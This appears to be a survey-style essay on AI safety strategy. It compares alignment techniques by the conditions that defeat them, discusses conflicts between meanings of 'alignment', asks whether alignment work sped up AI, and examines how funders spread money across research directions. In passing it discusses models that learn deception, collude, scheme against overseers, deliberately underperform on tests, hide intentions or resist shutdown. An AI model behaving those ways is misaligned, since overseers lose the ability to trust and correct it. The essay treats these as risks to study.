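Engineers call the use of several redundant protections defence in depth. A nuclear power station, for example, has reliable equipment, plus monitoring and emergency plans in case the equipment fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether alignment techniques differ enough for this to work. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated.

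The comparison covers seven techniques. Three train a model on feedback, one from people, one from another AI that applies written rules, and one from a weaker supervisor. The fourth is debate between AI systems. In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns of internal activity that go with concepts such as honesty, and adjust them. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into pieces for weak AIs to solve, trains a stronger AI on the combined result, and repeats the process. The last, Scientist AI, is a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

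Dung and Mai then consider seven conditions that might defeat a technique. This is their summary of which techniques are vulnerable to each:

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Iterated amplification | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay the cost of safety | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
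| AI becomes extremely capable or improves suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Models learn to deceive early in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Training on a narrow fault causes wide misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
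| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

They reached these judgements by reasoning about each design. For instance, collusion can't defeat human feedback because no AI takes part in giving it. They call the analysis exploratory, and it is not always consistent. In their discussion, they say iterated amplification may be open to both deception and collusion, which would raise its weaknesses from two to four.

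The techniques that are easiest for companies to adopt share the most weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have exactly the same weaknesses, and human feedback differs from them only on collusion, so a company that used all three would have little more protection than if it used one. Scientist AI and amplification avoid most of these weaknesses, but they sacrifice so much performance or need so much human labour that companies in a race are unlikely to adopt them.

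Dung and Mai therefore suggest that publicly funded projects should pursue the expensive techniques, especially Scientist AI, and that political work should make developers more willing to pay for safety. They want developers to study how to fit debate into their usual training, because debate and representation engineering have nearly opposite weaknesses. They also recommend more research on how good behaviour carries over to new situations, since a failure to carry over threatens six of the seven techniques. They would often prefer a less reliable technique that fails differently from the rest to a more reliable one that fails in the same way, as in the example of the replaced safeguard.

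The advice to combine debate with representation engineering is reasonable, but the pair protects less than it seems to. Only debate would still work if models learned to deceive early, while four other conditions would leave only representation engineering working, and neither would work if good behaviour didn't carry over. The developer would usually have just one working safeguard, which could still fail for other reasons. Debate, for example, could fail if human judges found a good lie easier to believe than the truth.

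Counting shared weaknesses also doesn't show how likely each one is. Two techniques that share five weaknesses, each with a 1% chance of arising, have at most a 5% chance of failing together for those reasons, which is lower than the risk from a single shared weakness with a 20% chance of arising. People with the takeover model would put most of the probability on early deception, so they would rank the techniques differently from people with the repair model.

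Some techniques are also hard to combine. Developers today give a model most of its abilities first and shape its behaviour afterwards, whereas debate and amplification assume that it learns both together. A community can still keep an incompatible training method in reserve, in case current training turns out to produce systems that resist being shut down. Dung and Mai left monitoring, safety tests and governance out of their comparison, but they think these could add a lot because they work so differently from the techniques they compared.

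### When one kind of alignment harms another

Research directions can also undo one another's work. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, distinguish three things that researchers mean by "alignment". They differ in what researchers are trying to align, as well as in the standard it should meet:

- Task reliability concerns a model's measurable behaviour. The model is aligned if it does what its developers and users want, so making it better at following instructions or describing pictures counts as alignment.
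- Social judiciousness concerns a system in the setting where people use it. The system is misaligned if it creates or worsens harmful social trends. A recommender system that maximises clicks may do exactly what its designers intended and still fail this standard by making people addicted.
- Takeover avoidance concerns the goals of very capable future systems. A system is misaligned if it steers the world towards outcomes that people don't want.

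The main conflict arises because some harms come from incompetence and others from competence. Someone worried about misinformation will want developers to reduce how often language models invent facts, as they sometimes do. But a model that gets more facts right is more capable. It may also have more information about its own situation, which could help it scheme against its overseers or deliberately do badly on a test. Someone worried about takeover may therefore object to the improvement unless developers also add specific countermeasures.

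Another conflict arises because developers can check whether a model does a given task much more easily than whether it avoids every possible fault. Training a model to do better at mathematics can make it invent facts more often. Jha and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which invented facts more often than GPT-4.5. Similarly, training a model until its written reasoning looks harmless may teach it to hide its intentions.

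They make five recommendations:

1. Researchers should separate broad policy aims from the properties of models that they study. Someone who fears that people will gradually lose power to AI might want chatbots to flatter users less and correct them more. Another person with the same fear might object that such chatbots would give their developers too much influence over what people believe.
2. They should acknowledge differences in method. Some critics dismiss research on takeover as speculative, but any theory about AI's effects on society involves speculation too, and so does the claim that a benchmark measures real ability. These are differences of degree.
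3. They should state what they want to align and to what standard, and major conferences should have separate submission tracks and reviewers for the different kinds of alignment. One citation study found that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety tend to cite their own side.
4. They should use more specific terms. Nobody has a superintelligent system to study, so a researcher might say that she is testing "preference alignment" in current models. A critic could then dispute whether the model has preferences without having to reject the whole worry about takeover. People who study social harms should likewise distinguish biased training data from malicious use. More varied photographs may make facial recognition more accurate for darker-skinned people, but this won't protect them from police who misuse it.
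5. They should explain these differences to policymakers. The EU AI Act refers to alignment with human intent without distinguishing the three meanings, although an audit for demographic bias needs different methods from an audit for self-replication.

Jha and colleagues also answer three alternative views. The first is that disagreements about alignment are purely about values, or that a single concept covers all three meanings of the word. They reply that no single ideal can unify the three meanings if a measure helps one and harms another. They add that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so people who give it low priority must think it implausible, which is a disagreement about facts.

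Both replies go too far. A community can want AI to go well overall and still trade one danger against another, just as a car buyer can want one good car even though a heavier frame makes it safer but less efficient. A researcher might also believe that an AI takeover is plausible but work on bias because she is better at it or sees no way to prevent a takeover.

The second view is that the three ideals rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues find this more plausible, and they accept that independent evaluations and filtering training data may serve all three. But an official who orders an evaluation might still choose the wrong property to test. Jha and colleagues haven't found a published argument that the ideals are broadly complementary, but they haven't shown that conflicts are common or large either. For example, reducing false statements might prevent a great deal of harm while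 making scheming only slightly easier.

The third view is that such claims need data on what researchers do. The reply is that researchers have to define the conflict before they can measure it. Jha and colleagues propose studying how often work that reduces models' false statements also improves abilities relevant to scheming, and whether models with more situational awareness are better at hiding abilities from testers. If the effects are tiny, researchers could mostly ignore the conflict.

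### Did alignment research speed up AI?

Ngo thinks one such conflict has already shaped the whole field. The alignment community planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities (what AI systems can do), but *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) argues that the community's members did much to speed up AI at the three leading companies.

At OpenAI, researchers including Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving trained language models on human feedback as a first step toward finding ways for people to supervise very capable systems. The training also made the models much more useful. Other safety-minded researchers worked on WebGPT, a model that could look things up online, partly because this might make it more honest. A member of the team later described ChatGPT as WebGPT without the web. In 2020 Irving, by then at DeepMind, helped start its first large language model. Anthropic's first paper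 described building a general assistant as a way to study alignment directly. Ngo thinks someone who only wanted to make AI more capable would have done much the same work.

He also criticises the "overhang" argument, a common justification for this work. If some ingredient of AI progress, such as computing power, builds up unused, AI might improve dangerously fast when someone exploits it. Some researchers therefore argued that faster progress now would mean slower progress later. Ngo replies that people used this argument to defend speeding up whichever ingredient they worked on, and assumed that something else would limit progress. If researchers speed up algorithms, investment and public interest at once, little is left to slow progress.

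Whether this work did harm depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose dangerous AI will arrive in 10 years and researchers need 12 years to make it safe, leaving them two years short. A project that saves one year of safety work but brings dangerous AI forward by two years leaves them three years short. But suppose 18 months of that two-year speedup would have happened anyway because of another company. Researchers would then be 3.5 years short without the project, so the project helps by half a year.

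Christiano has argued that human feedback made little difference to ChatGPT's impact, because training on examples of good dialogue would have worked about as well. Ngo answers that OpenAI's labellers preferred a small model trained with feedback to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times larger, which he believes was trained on good examples. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, notes that the small model had probably learned to please those particular labellers, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of feedback. Ngo thinks that language models would have arrived without OpenAI as computing became cheaper, so the dispute is largely about timing.

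Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, gave the most detailed reply to Ngo's essay. He said he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, and that he should change course if those choices had made things worse. But he thinks alignment research will inevitably make AI more commercially valuable, because many of the faults customers notice are alignment faults. Faster progress alone therefore doesn't show that the research was a mistake. Marks also thinks things could have gone much worse, because today's models could cause far more havoc than they do, they write out reasoning that people can monitor, and they are useful for tasks whose results are hard to check. He partly credits this to the decision to build AI from language models, though he finds the arguments about overhangs weak.

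Ngo responded that nobody can reliably evaluate such alternative histories, and that much of what went well was luck. That is a fair reason to doubt Marks's optimism, but it also means Ngo can't show that the total effect was harmful, and he says he isn't confident that it was. He is confident that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intended shouldn't have great power.

He has a better answer to the excuse that somebody else would have done the work. The people most likely to have done it were often other alignment researchers making the same excuse. If any one of three groups could bring AI forward by two years, and each expects the other two to go ahead anyway, each counts its own effect as zero. But if all three held back, AI would arrive two years later.

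A reader writing as Raemon took up Wei Dai's point that companies have their own reasons to fix obvious problems. If so, solving those problems earlier may just bring the dangerous period forward, leaving fewer years to work on less obvious ones. Another reader objected that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to fix without being obvious enough for the world to stop AI development until someone fixes it. Early work on such a problem could still be valuable.

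The researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that people get almost no credit for holding back work that could speed up AI. In early 2023 his group discussed giving language models space to think before answering, and noticed other easy ways to make them more capable. It published none of this and worked on theory instead. He says the group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding has since improved. He thinks it would probably have grown if it had pursued those ideas. If his experience is typical, the field will tend to fill with people whose work speeds up AI, even if most of its members would prefer otherwise.

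Researchers can't avoid the problem by refusing to work on capabilities, because questions about what a model can do keep arising in research on how to make it safe. Ngo accepts this, and wants people of integrity to seek deep scientific understanding and to say publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, so that others can see when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Some of his readers pointed out that a deep theory of intelligence could also speed up AI. But if a researcher had written down in 2019 that an overhang made it safe to improve language models, her colleagues could at least have asked her about it as investment soared.

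### Stopping the race or making it go well

If safety work inside a race tends to speed it up, some people will prefer to stop the race. In *Plan 1 and Plan 2* (2025), Plan 1 is to get governments to agree internationally to stop the race to superintelligence and to build it safely later, while Plan 2 is to make its arrival go well even if the race continues. The post responds to the physicist Max Tegmark, who had divided the AI safety community into people who want to race safely and people who don't want to race. Its author, who is pessimistic about alignment, thinks that asking people which side they are on makes the plans look more opposed than they are.

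The plans support each other. If governments fail to agree, the world will need whatever safety methods Plan 2 has produced, and an agreement would give researchers more time to develop those methods. Experiments that reveal dangerous behaviour can help persuade governments to act. A slowdown would also help with two conditions Dung and Mai fear, sudden improvement in AI and an unwillingness to pay for safety. The two plans may also fail for different reasons, since Plan 1 depends on diplomacy and Plan 2 largely on technical methods.

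The two plans do compete for money and people. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argues that Plan 2 gets far more funding, because most work on AI policy doesn't try to stop the race. If so, the next dollar may do more good in Plan 1 even if Plan 2 is more likely to work. Suppose Plan 1 has a 20% chance of success with unlimited staff and Plan 2 has a 40% chance, with the same diminishing returns as in the earlier examples. Ten people work on Plan 1 and 90 on Plan 2. If the plans succeed or fail independently and either is enough, the next person would add about 0.22 percentage points in Plan 1 and 0.13 in Plan 2. But the paper gives no funding figures, so the real imbalance could be smaller. Competition for people may be milder than competition for money, since a good diplomat and a good programmer are rarely candidates for the same job. Some people do have to choose, though, including the paper's author,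 who was moving to Plan 1 after more than three years of alignment research.

Credibility may be harder to share. One concern in the post is people who want status and persuade themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they will do it most safely. Sincere supporters of Plan 2 often work alongside them and may become reluctant to say publicly that stopping would be good. Marks, trying to restate Ngo's position, described a related concern that a company can use its respected safety researchers to attract people to jobs that speed up the race, even if the researchers oppose this. In the example above, one more person on Plan 2 would do more harm than good if her joining a company lowered Plan 1's chance of success from 3.6% to less than about 3.4%.

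Plan 1 can also harm Plan 2. One reader of *Plan 1 and Plan 2* wrote that some people hesitate about a pause because it might become less stable the longer it lasted, or create a bureaucracy that made sensible AI development harder. Others think that governments won't agree to a pause until they have seen a frightening demonstration, so developers should build a lead and then use it to slow down. The researcher Carl Shulman argues that a pause would achieve more later, when AI is closer to being dangerous, and that an early voluntary pause could use up the willingness to pause then.

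Shulman's argument is a reason to prepare for a pause before asking for one. Supporters of both plans could work on ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement and on tests that would show when a pause had become urgent. They would still disagree about when to stop, and a company that expects to use its lead for safety has an incentive to keep deciding that it is too early.

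## Who should do the spreading, and how divergent judgements are combined in practice

If the community wants people working on both diplomacy and technical methods, or on ten research directions at once, somebody has to divide the work. Each researcher could hedge by working on several directions, or commit to one and leave funders and employers to make sure others cover the rest.

### Commit or hedge

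The time lost in switching between directions is a reason for each researcher to commit to one. In the example of 100 researchers and two models of AI risk, the community had a 64% chance of success with 60 people on direction A and 40 on direction B. The total effort on each direction would be the same if everyone spent three days a week on A and two on B. But if keeping up with both took a fifth of each person's working time, the chance would fall to about 56%. The loss would be greater still because few people are equally good at both.

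A researcher still has her own reasons to hedge. The community benefits equally whichever of its members chose the right direction, but she may lose her career if hers fails. A little hedging can also help the community. Suppose there is a 30% chance that her direction will prove worthless after five years, and that she would then need two years to retrain. If she spends 10% of the five years learning another direction well enough to switch at once, she gives up half a year of work and saves 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 years on average. The net gain is only 0.1 years, but hedging may also make her more willing to admit that her direction has failed.

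Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gives donors similar advice. Its *Worldview Diversification* says that small donors, or those with strong convictions, can sensibly focus on one area, while the foundation itself gives enough to support several. A researcher is like a small donor because her work hardly changes how much the next person working in the same direction can add. But if all the small donors choose the same area, somebody has to notice and fill the gaps.

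### Waiting for someone else to go

Researchers may see a gap and still not fill it, and this can become more likely as the number who could fill it grows. Suppose a neglected direction needs one person, and several researchers would be glad to see the work done, but whoever does it gives up a fifth of that benefit, perhaps because the job is lonely or badly paid. Each is indifferent between doing the work and staying out when there is a 20% chance that nobody else will do it. With two researchers, each therefore stays out 20% of the time, and the work goes undone 4% of the time. With ten, each stays out about 84% of the time, and the work goes undone about 17% of the time.

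Researchers don't need a central planner to avoid all choosing the same direction. If each of 100 researchers chose direction A with 60% probability and direction B with 40%, the split would rarely be more than ten people away from the ideal 60–40. Random choice works less well in small groups, since five researchers would all choose A about 8% of the time. A public list of who is working on what would help, and so would a funder willing to pay one person to work on the direction nobody else has chosen.

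The funder then needs to decide which neglected projects are worth funding. Its advisers will disagree for the same reasons as everybody else. If it averages their scores, a project that one adviser loves and the others consider useless will usually lose to a project that all of them find acceptable.

### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants, mostly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It combines its advisers' judgements with a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process". As Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes it, the process has five steps:

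1. Each evaluator, or "Recommender", states how much she values each further dollar to each applicant. In an early version she did this by setting the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between them.
2. The evaluators discuss the applicants, vote on which ones to discuss further, and revise their curves.
3. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, to state how much he values letting each one direct another dollar.
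4. An algorithm lets the evaluators take turns. At each turn, it gives a small sum to whichever applicant that evaluator now values most, allowing for what the applicant has already received.
5. The funder looks at the result and can make final changes.

Suppose Maya, Owen and Grace have $900,000 to give away in steps of $100,000, with equal shares. Maya's favourite applicant is a theory group, Owen's is a testing laboratory and Grace's is a policy institute. Each thinks the other two favourites are worthless, but all three quite like a training programme. These are their values for each further $100,000:

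| Applicant | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her or his own favourite | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| The training programme | 7 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| The other two favourites | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rounds, all three give to their own favourites, valuing the first $100,000 at 10 and the second at 8. A third $100,000 would be worth only 5, so Maya gives hers to the training programme instead. Owen then values the programme's next $100,000 at 6.6 and Grace values the one after that at 6.2, so they do the same. The three favourites end up with $200,000 each and the programme with $300,000.

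Averaging instead gives the programme the whole $900,000, provided its value keeps falling by 0.4 with each $100,000. Everyone would then value even its ninth $100,000 at 3.8, whereas the theory group's first $100,000 has an average value of (10 + 0 + 0) / 3 ≈ 3.3.

Each evaluator values the result of averaging at 48.6 and the result of the S-process at 37.8, so averaging does better here. When Maya funds the theory group, she ignores the benefit Owen and Grace would have got from a grant to the programme. Taking turns can therefore produce a result that everyone likes less than the averaged one.

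But averaging works only if evaluators report the values they actually believe. Two projects can easily differ a hundredfold in impact, yet in one early round no evaluator entered values that differed by even a factor of ten. If Maya thinks the theory group is worth 100 but writes 10 to avoid looking extreme, averaging will miss the grant that matters most to her. Averaging also lets an evaluator gain influence by multiplying all her numbers by ten, unless the fund corrects for it. When evaluators take turns instead, multiplying the numbers has no effect because the algorithm uses only the order of her preferences.

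Evaluators who take turns can still use other tactics. Suppose Maya and Owen both rank the same small project first, and it can use only $100,000. Whoever funds it has less left for other projects, so Maya might pretend to dislike it and let Owen fund it. The process relies on evaluators being willing to avoid this tactic, and on a funder who can stop inviting those who use it.

Harmful projects are a more serious problem. The fund says that its method favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, and that its results don't reflect the group's average opinion. If a harmful project has a 10% chance of impressing any one evaluator, it has a 72% chance of impressing at least one of twelve who judge independently. The real danger is smaller, because an evaluator who likes the project must also prefer it to everything else she could fund, and her colleagues can try to talk her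 out of it. In the 2023 round they could also publicly disown a grant, though nobody did. For research that might speed up AI, the fund could reasonably also let evaluators enter negative values.

### What happened in 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) makes it possible to compare the two methods on real grants. The fund divided twelve evaluators among a Main Track and two smaller tracks, for applicants whose work promotes freedom or fairness. It also created a simulated evaluator whose curves were an average of everybody's, weighted to give each person equal influence. These are the recommendations for four organisations that got most of their money from one or two of these sources:

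| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| PIBBSS (theory of intelligence) | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 |
| FAR.AI (technical safety) | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |

If the fund had only averaged its evaluators' opinions, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has many critics in the field, would probably have received much less, and FAR.AI more. The table can't prove this, because each evaluator reacts to what the others have already given. The simulated evaluator may have seen no need to add to the $1.6 million MIRI already had. Two of the six Main Track evaluators also work at MIRI, and conflict-of-interest rules may have kept them from funding it.

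The simulated evaluator directed only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million. This mixture seems sensible because it gives widely liked projects a chance at funding without giving them all the money, which reduces the problem that Maya, Owen and Grace had.

Taking turns doesn't give evaluators equal influence. The three on the Freedom Track directed an average of about $4.7 million each and the three on the Fairness Track about $0.6 million each, although the fund had expected both tracks to recommend $2–4 million in total. The amount each evaluator directs depends partly on how much the funder trusts her. The process therefore spreads money across several evaluators' opinions, but one funder still chooses the evaluators.

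### A budget for each outlook

Coefficient Giving divides its money among sets of assumptions instead of among advisers. It recognises four "worldviews", which focus on global health, catastrophic risk, scientific progress, and a moral concern that includes animals, and it funds each according to how credible it finds that worldview overall. Its main defence is that some values have no common scale. For example, work against factory farming may look far better than any health programme to someone who thinks animal suffering matters even a little, and worthless to someone who thinks it doesn't matter at all. More data on farms won't settle their disagreement. In an earlier defence, Open Philanthropy imagined people with different values agreeing on rules before they knew which of them would be rich, and thought they would probably choose some form of worldview diversification.

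This argument is weaker for models of AI risk. A funder could give each model its own budget, but people who hold the takeover and repair models mostly want to prevent the same disasters and disagree about the facts, so they can compare research by how much it reduces the chance of a catastrophe. The argument fits the structural model better, because the facts alone can't determine how bad permanent inequality would be compared with extinction.

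Critics say a funder who allowed for diminishing returns wouldn't need fixed budgets. *Post on maximizing EV by diversifying w declining marginal* points out that diminishing returns can justify supporting two causes without appeal to moral uncertainty. Coefficient Giving accepts diminishing returns as another reason to diversify, but says it allocates mainly by credibility and admits that this won't maximise impact by any single standard.

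Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, shows that fixed budgets can lead to less progress in every direction than a funder could get by moving money between them. Suppose a funder gives interpretability and governance $10 million each every year. In the first year interpretability has the better applicants, so moving $1 million to it from governance would gain 10 units of interpretability progress and lose 2 of governance progress. In the second year governance has the better applicants, so moving $1 million back would gain 3 units of governance progress and lose 5 of interpretability progress. With both moves, the funder would end up with 5 more units of interpretability progress and 1 more of governance progress. Supporters of either direction should prefer this, but the fixed budgets prevent it. Sempere thinks that following each moral theory a fixed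 share of the time has the same flaw.

One remedy, suggested in a later Open Philanthropy post, is to treat worldviews as agents that trade parts of their budgets, so that more money goes to whichever has outstanding opportunities at the time. Sempere accepts that trading could fix the inconsistency but calls it a hack, because the exchange rate would depend on how well each side bargained. He would rather have funders directly estimate the relative value of work in different areas, and guesses that better estimates would cost less than $10 million, very little for a foundation with tens of billions of dollars.

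He also admits that such estimates are still very rudimentary for work on the long-term future, which weakens his case on AI risk. A funder who moved money every year on bad estimates might lose more than one who kept fixed shares, and organisations find it hard to keep staff if their area's budget doubles one year and halves the next. Alexander Berger, who leads Coefficient Giving, has said that he is not ready to treat a lack of philosophical rigour as a devastating objection. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* quotes his explanation: "I just trust philosophy a little bit less." That is a reasonable defence of keeping rough shares for now, but it doesn't justify refusing an obvious trade. Rebalancing every three years or so would capture many of the gains and still let organisations plan.

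The S-process already combines the two ideas. Each evaluator controls a share of the money, much as a worldview does, and her curves allow for diminishing returns within that share. Owen and Maya don't need to agree on what a unit of progress is worth, and neither has to keep funding a favourite that has run out of good uses for money.

### What institutions say they do

MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, says it supports a diverse portfolio of research agendas that might be useful in different scenarios. Its list has included interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities, AI systems that don't pursue goals, theories about future systems, and governance. One critic thought AI would soon do much of this research, so the programme should train people to find flaws in others' work. MATS replied that progress on one agenda also helps others, for instance when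 better interpretability makes audits more thorough. Its choices matter more as it grows. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years and that admission is almost as competitive as Harvard's.

Funders' calls for proposals are also broad. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research, from attacks on current models to theoretical work, and expected to spend about $40 million. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned a Main Track with six evaluators and $10–20 million. It kept the Freedom and Fairness tracks, and *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* adds separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. But a call only determines what people may apply for. If most applicants to a call with 21 areas want to work on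 the same three, most of the people it funds will work on those three.

AI companies use similar language. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic describes a portfolio meant to cover optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In the pessimistic ones, where nobody can make advanced AI safe, it sees its job as gathering evidence of this and raising the alarm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. That is sensible for a technical team, but someone with the structural model will find little of their agenda in the paper.

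### Where the money goes

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the 89 organisations in the fund's 2025 round using their websites, and estimated that 86% of the money went to AI and 7% to biological risks. The published grants also show roughly how the AI money was divided. Thirteen organisations that mainly do policy research or advocacy received about $8.8 million, a quarter of the round. Seven grants to people and groups working on mathematical or conceptual theory, including Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell, totalled about $1.7 million, or 5%. Different category boundaries would change these figures, but policy and advocacy would still have received much more than theory.

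Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024, according to Transformer. The article dates from late 2025, so that is roughly $100 million a year, over three times the AI share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. Even a careful method for combining twelve evaluators' opinions can therefore have only a limited effect on the field's diversity if one larger foundation makes most of the decisions.

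The Survival and Flourishing Fund has tried to bring in other donors. In 2025 it offered $9.7 million as matching pledges, which recipients get only if outsiders also give. About $1.4 million of MIRI's grant was matching money. Matching reduces recipients' dependence on one funder, though it favours groups that are good at raising money.

### A small and close community

Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, argues that the field's ideas are less varied than the number of organisations suggests. Funders and researchers often come from the effective altruism movement, live in a few cities, and work with their friends and partners. Dan Hendrycks blames the surge of interest in interpretability partly on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers close to them. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore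 their conferences and rediscover existing methods. A paper on AI "scheming" warns that most of the research comes from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected such behaviour. It compares these researchers to the scientists who, fifty years ago, were too quick to interpret apes' gestures as language.

Researchers told Transformer why they work this way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Alex Altair, who recently recruited for a new research team, found it much easier to hire people he already knew than to vet strangers. AI safety was a small field for most of its history, so it isn't surprising that the people who worked in it know one another.

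The need for speed can justify publishing before review, but it doesn't justify going without outside criticism. David Krueger found that some researchers avoided academic venues because everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them. They could publish at once and pay an outside specialist to criticise the work afterwards. Friendships between researchers are better evidence that they share assumptions than that they work on a narrow range of topics. If one housemate works on governance and the other on interpretability, the community covers both directions but may miss a mistake that both housemates make.

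*Have we already lost*, a retrospective from April 2026, raises a different worry, that the community has largely gone "all-in" on Anthropic and lost its independence. Its second part estimates that Anthropic employed more of the field's talent, weighted by skill, than any other organisation in 2024, and a clear majority by 2026. This estimate is the author's impression and is not based on data. Readers called the claim of lost independence an exaggeration, since many other safety organisations exist. One thought the claim was plainly wrong about governance and public opinion but plausible about technical work.

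If the estimate is roughly right, the field is more concentrated than a count of organisations would suggest. Suppose one employer has 55% of the talent and nine others have 5% each. A standard measure of concentration squares the shares, adds them and takes the reciprocal:

1 / (0.55² + 9 × 0.05²) ≈ 3.1

By this measure, the ten organisations are as concentrated as three of equal size. Anthropic's staff work on many directions, so the community may still cover a wide range of approaches. But those staff all depend on one company's judgement about what to publish, when to release a model and whether the evidence has become alarming.

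*Have we already lost* doesn't treat the concentration of talent as clearly bad. On one common plan, a safety-minded company should lead the race so that it has room to use methods that are safer but less competitive, which requires talent to gather there. But the company may be wrong about an important question, or money and status may distort its reasoning. A funder who shares this worry can't simply outbid Anthropic for researchers. One reader pointed out that many of the most worrying behaviours don't appear in small models, and that companies publish late or not at all, so outsiders may spend months on something a company already knows. For technical researchers outside the companies, access to the largest models may therefore be worth more than another grant.
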